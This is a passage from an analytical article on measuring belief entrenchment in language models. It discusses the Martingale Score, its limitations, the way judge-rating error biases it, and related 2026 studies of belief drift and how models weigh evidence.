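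Qiu and colleagues accept part of this point when they call diversity loss a weaker condition than lock-in and an early indicator of it. It could be an early indicator if it usually happened before beliefs became fixed. Their simulation shows that diversity can fall during convergence, but it doesn't show how often such a fall leads to entrenchment or how often it comes from shared evidence. Separating the two columns of the table requires measuring how beliefs change.

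### The Martingale Score

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the lock-in study, proposes such a measure. It is based on the martingale property, a rule of rational belief that says the expected change in a belief is always zero. If you think a claim is 70% likely and expect to think it 80% likely after you've considered it further, you should already have raised your estimate. New evidence can still move the belief a long way, but you can't know the direction in advance.

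To calculate the score, one collects beliefs about many questions before and after some reasoning and fits a straight line:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. Suppose a model's belief in one claim goes from 0.7 to 0.8, and in another from 0.3 to 0.2. The prior beliefs differ by 0.4 and the changes differ by 0.2, so the slope is 0.5. Each belief moved further in the direction it already leaned. If the beliefs had moved to 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the slope would be −0.5.

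The score has to be computed over many questions because any single change in belief could be justified. A move from 0.7 to 0.8 is reasonable if the model found a good argument. Such moves are suspicious only if high beliefs regularly rise and low ones fall.

A score of 0 doesn't prove that a model is rational. If every belief rises by 0.1, the changes are predictable but the slope is 0, because the regression's constant term accounts for the whole shift. More seriously, a model whose beliefs never change also scores 0, however much evidence it ignores. The score suits He et al.'s definition of entrenchment as a systematic tendency to update in favour of existing leanings, but it doesn't measure a failure to update.

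### Scores from six models

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts from prediction sites, opinions from r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They were given no special instruction, told to think critically, or told to argue only for their existing belief.

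With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations had a positive score. Each score applies to a single step, so small values can add up. With a score of 0.10, beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4 would move to 0.61 and 0.39 after one step and to about 0.66 and 0.34 after five. Debate gave less consistent results. In debates about forecasts, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

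The instruction to argue only for the existing belief is a useful check because it should raise the score. The table gives the published scores for step-by-step reasoning, averaged over the six models.

| Instruction | Forecasts | Opinions | Paper reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Think critically | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Argue only for the existing belief | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

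Telling the models to be stubborn doubled the score on forecasts, as expected, but made little difference on opinions and lowered the average to about zero on paper reviews. All three negative scores in the step-by-step tests came from paper reviews with this instruction. This may be because a model told to be stubborn states an extreme belief at once. A belief that starts near 1 has little room to rise, so any later change is likely to lower it.

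The paper's averages hide this problem. The paper reports an average of 0.086 for step-by-step paper reviews, which matches the published scores only if one ignores the minus signs. With the signs included, the average is 0.057.

He and colleagues also compared the size of the score with accuracy. On forecasts, combinations with larger scores made less accurate predictions. At a score of about 0.04, the predictions were worse than giving every event a probability of 50%. This is the best evidence that the score detects something harmful, although a correlation can't establish that entrenchment caused the errors. They found no such relationship on paper reviews, and suggest that acceptance decisions may be too noisy a standard for judging accuracy.

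The models also reasoned only about information they already had, and He and colleagues leave the response to external evidence for later work. The positive scores therefore show that beliefs tend to drift towards their starting side during reasoning, but not that the models would resist a surprising fact.

### Whose belief is the judge reporting?

The score depends heavily on how one measures a belief. He et al. had GPT-4o read each reasoning step and assign a probability. They regard this as more reliable than asking models for their confidence, and closer to how a reader would understand the text. Two people each repeated the task on about 20 questions, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72.

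However, GPT-4o was instructed to give its own probability, as an independent observer, after reading each step. If a model is certain from the start and argues for one side for ten steps, GPT-4o may become convinced only gradually. Its probabilities would then rise and produce a positive score, although the model's belief never changed. Agreement between raters doesn't remove this concern, because human readers may also find a one-sided argument more convincing as it goes on.

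Random errors in the ratings have the opposite effect. If a prior rating is too high by chance, the next rating will probably be lower, so the belief appears to fall. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that this makes a perfectly rational agent look as if it overreacts to new data. When the errors in successive ratings are independent, the measured slope is

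measured M = (M × V − E) / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true prior beliefs and E is the variance of the rating errors. If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors one of 0.1, a rational agent with M = 0 gets a measured score of −0.01/0.05 = −0.20. An agent with a true score of 0.10 gets −0.12, so the error would hide its entrenchment completely. This kind of error can't explain why He and colleagues found so many positive scores, but it does make scores from different judges hard to compare.

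Akke and colleagues corrected for the error and found the opposite result. They had five language models choose experiments in seven tasks, such as improving a protein or a chemical reaction, and showed the models the results after each round. Every model overreacted to the new data, even when the prompt contained chemical names that could have triggered strong prior beliefs. The largest changes came in the first round. The researchers measured beliefs from both the models' written reasoning and the experiments the models chose. The two measures correlated at 0.76, so the finding doesn't depend only on a judge's reading.

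The two papers don't necessarily conflict. He and colleagues studied models that reasoned without new information, while Akke and colleagues supplied new measurements in every round. A model could drift towards its initial belief when it receives no new information, yet give too much weight to the latest result when it does. A Martingale Score from one setting is therefore poor evidence about the other.

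### Reading beliefs without a judge

For multiple-choice questions, one can read a model's belief directly from the probabilities it assigns to the answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Drift to Coherence*, where they asked Llama-3.1-8B the same question repeatedly and kept its earlier answers in its context. The average probabilities shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers, which violates the martingale property, and then settled. Most of the shift disappeared when the sequence started with five answers that the model had given independently.

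Kim and colleagues point out that settling down is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove that it holds. Still, the same model would look irrational if measured early and coherent if measured late. In this experiment too, the model received no new evidence, since it saw only its own answers.

A model's internal probabilities and its written statements may also give different results. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured both during games with hidden information and compared each change in belief with the change Bayes' rule required. The match worsened over time for both measures, but more for the internal beliefs, whose match in the simpler games had dropped to less than half its initial value by round 10. An operator who relied on the model's statements would have underestimated the decline.

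Controlling the evidence gives a more direct test. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) changed only the position of one compelling item in the prompt, which shouldn't change a consistent reader's conclusion. It also paired a supporting finding with an otherwise identical finding in the opposite direction, then checked whether their joint effect matched what their separate effects implied. The models' beliefs changed with both the order and the combination of the evidence.

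The same approach could test for entrenchment. A researcher could give a model strong evidence for a claim in one run and equally strong evidence against it in another, then compare the two changes in belief. An entrenched model would respond much more to the evidence that supported its existing view. The comparison would also reveal a model that responded to neither, even though its Martingale Score would be 0.
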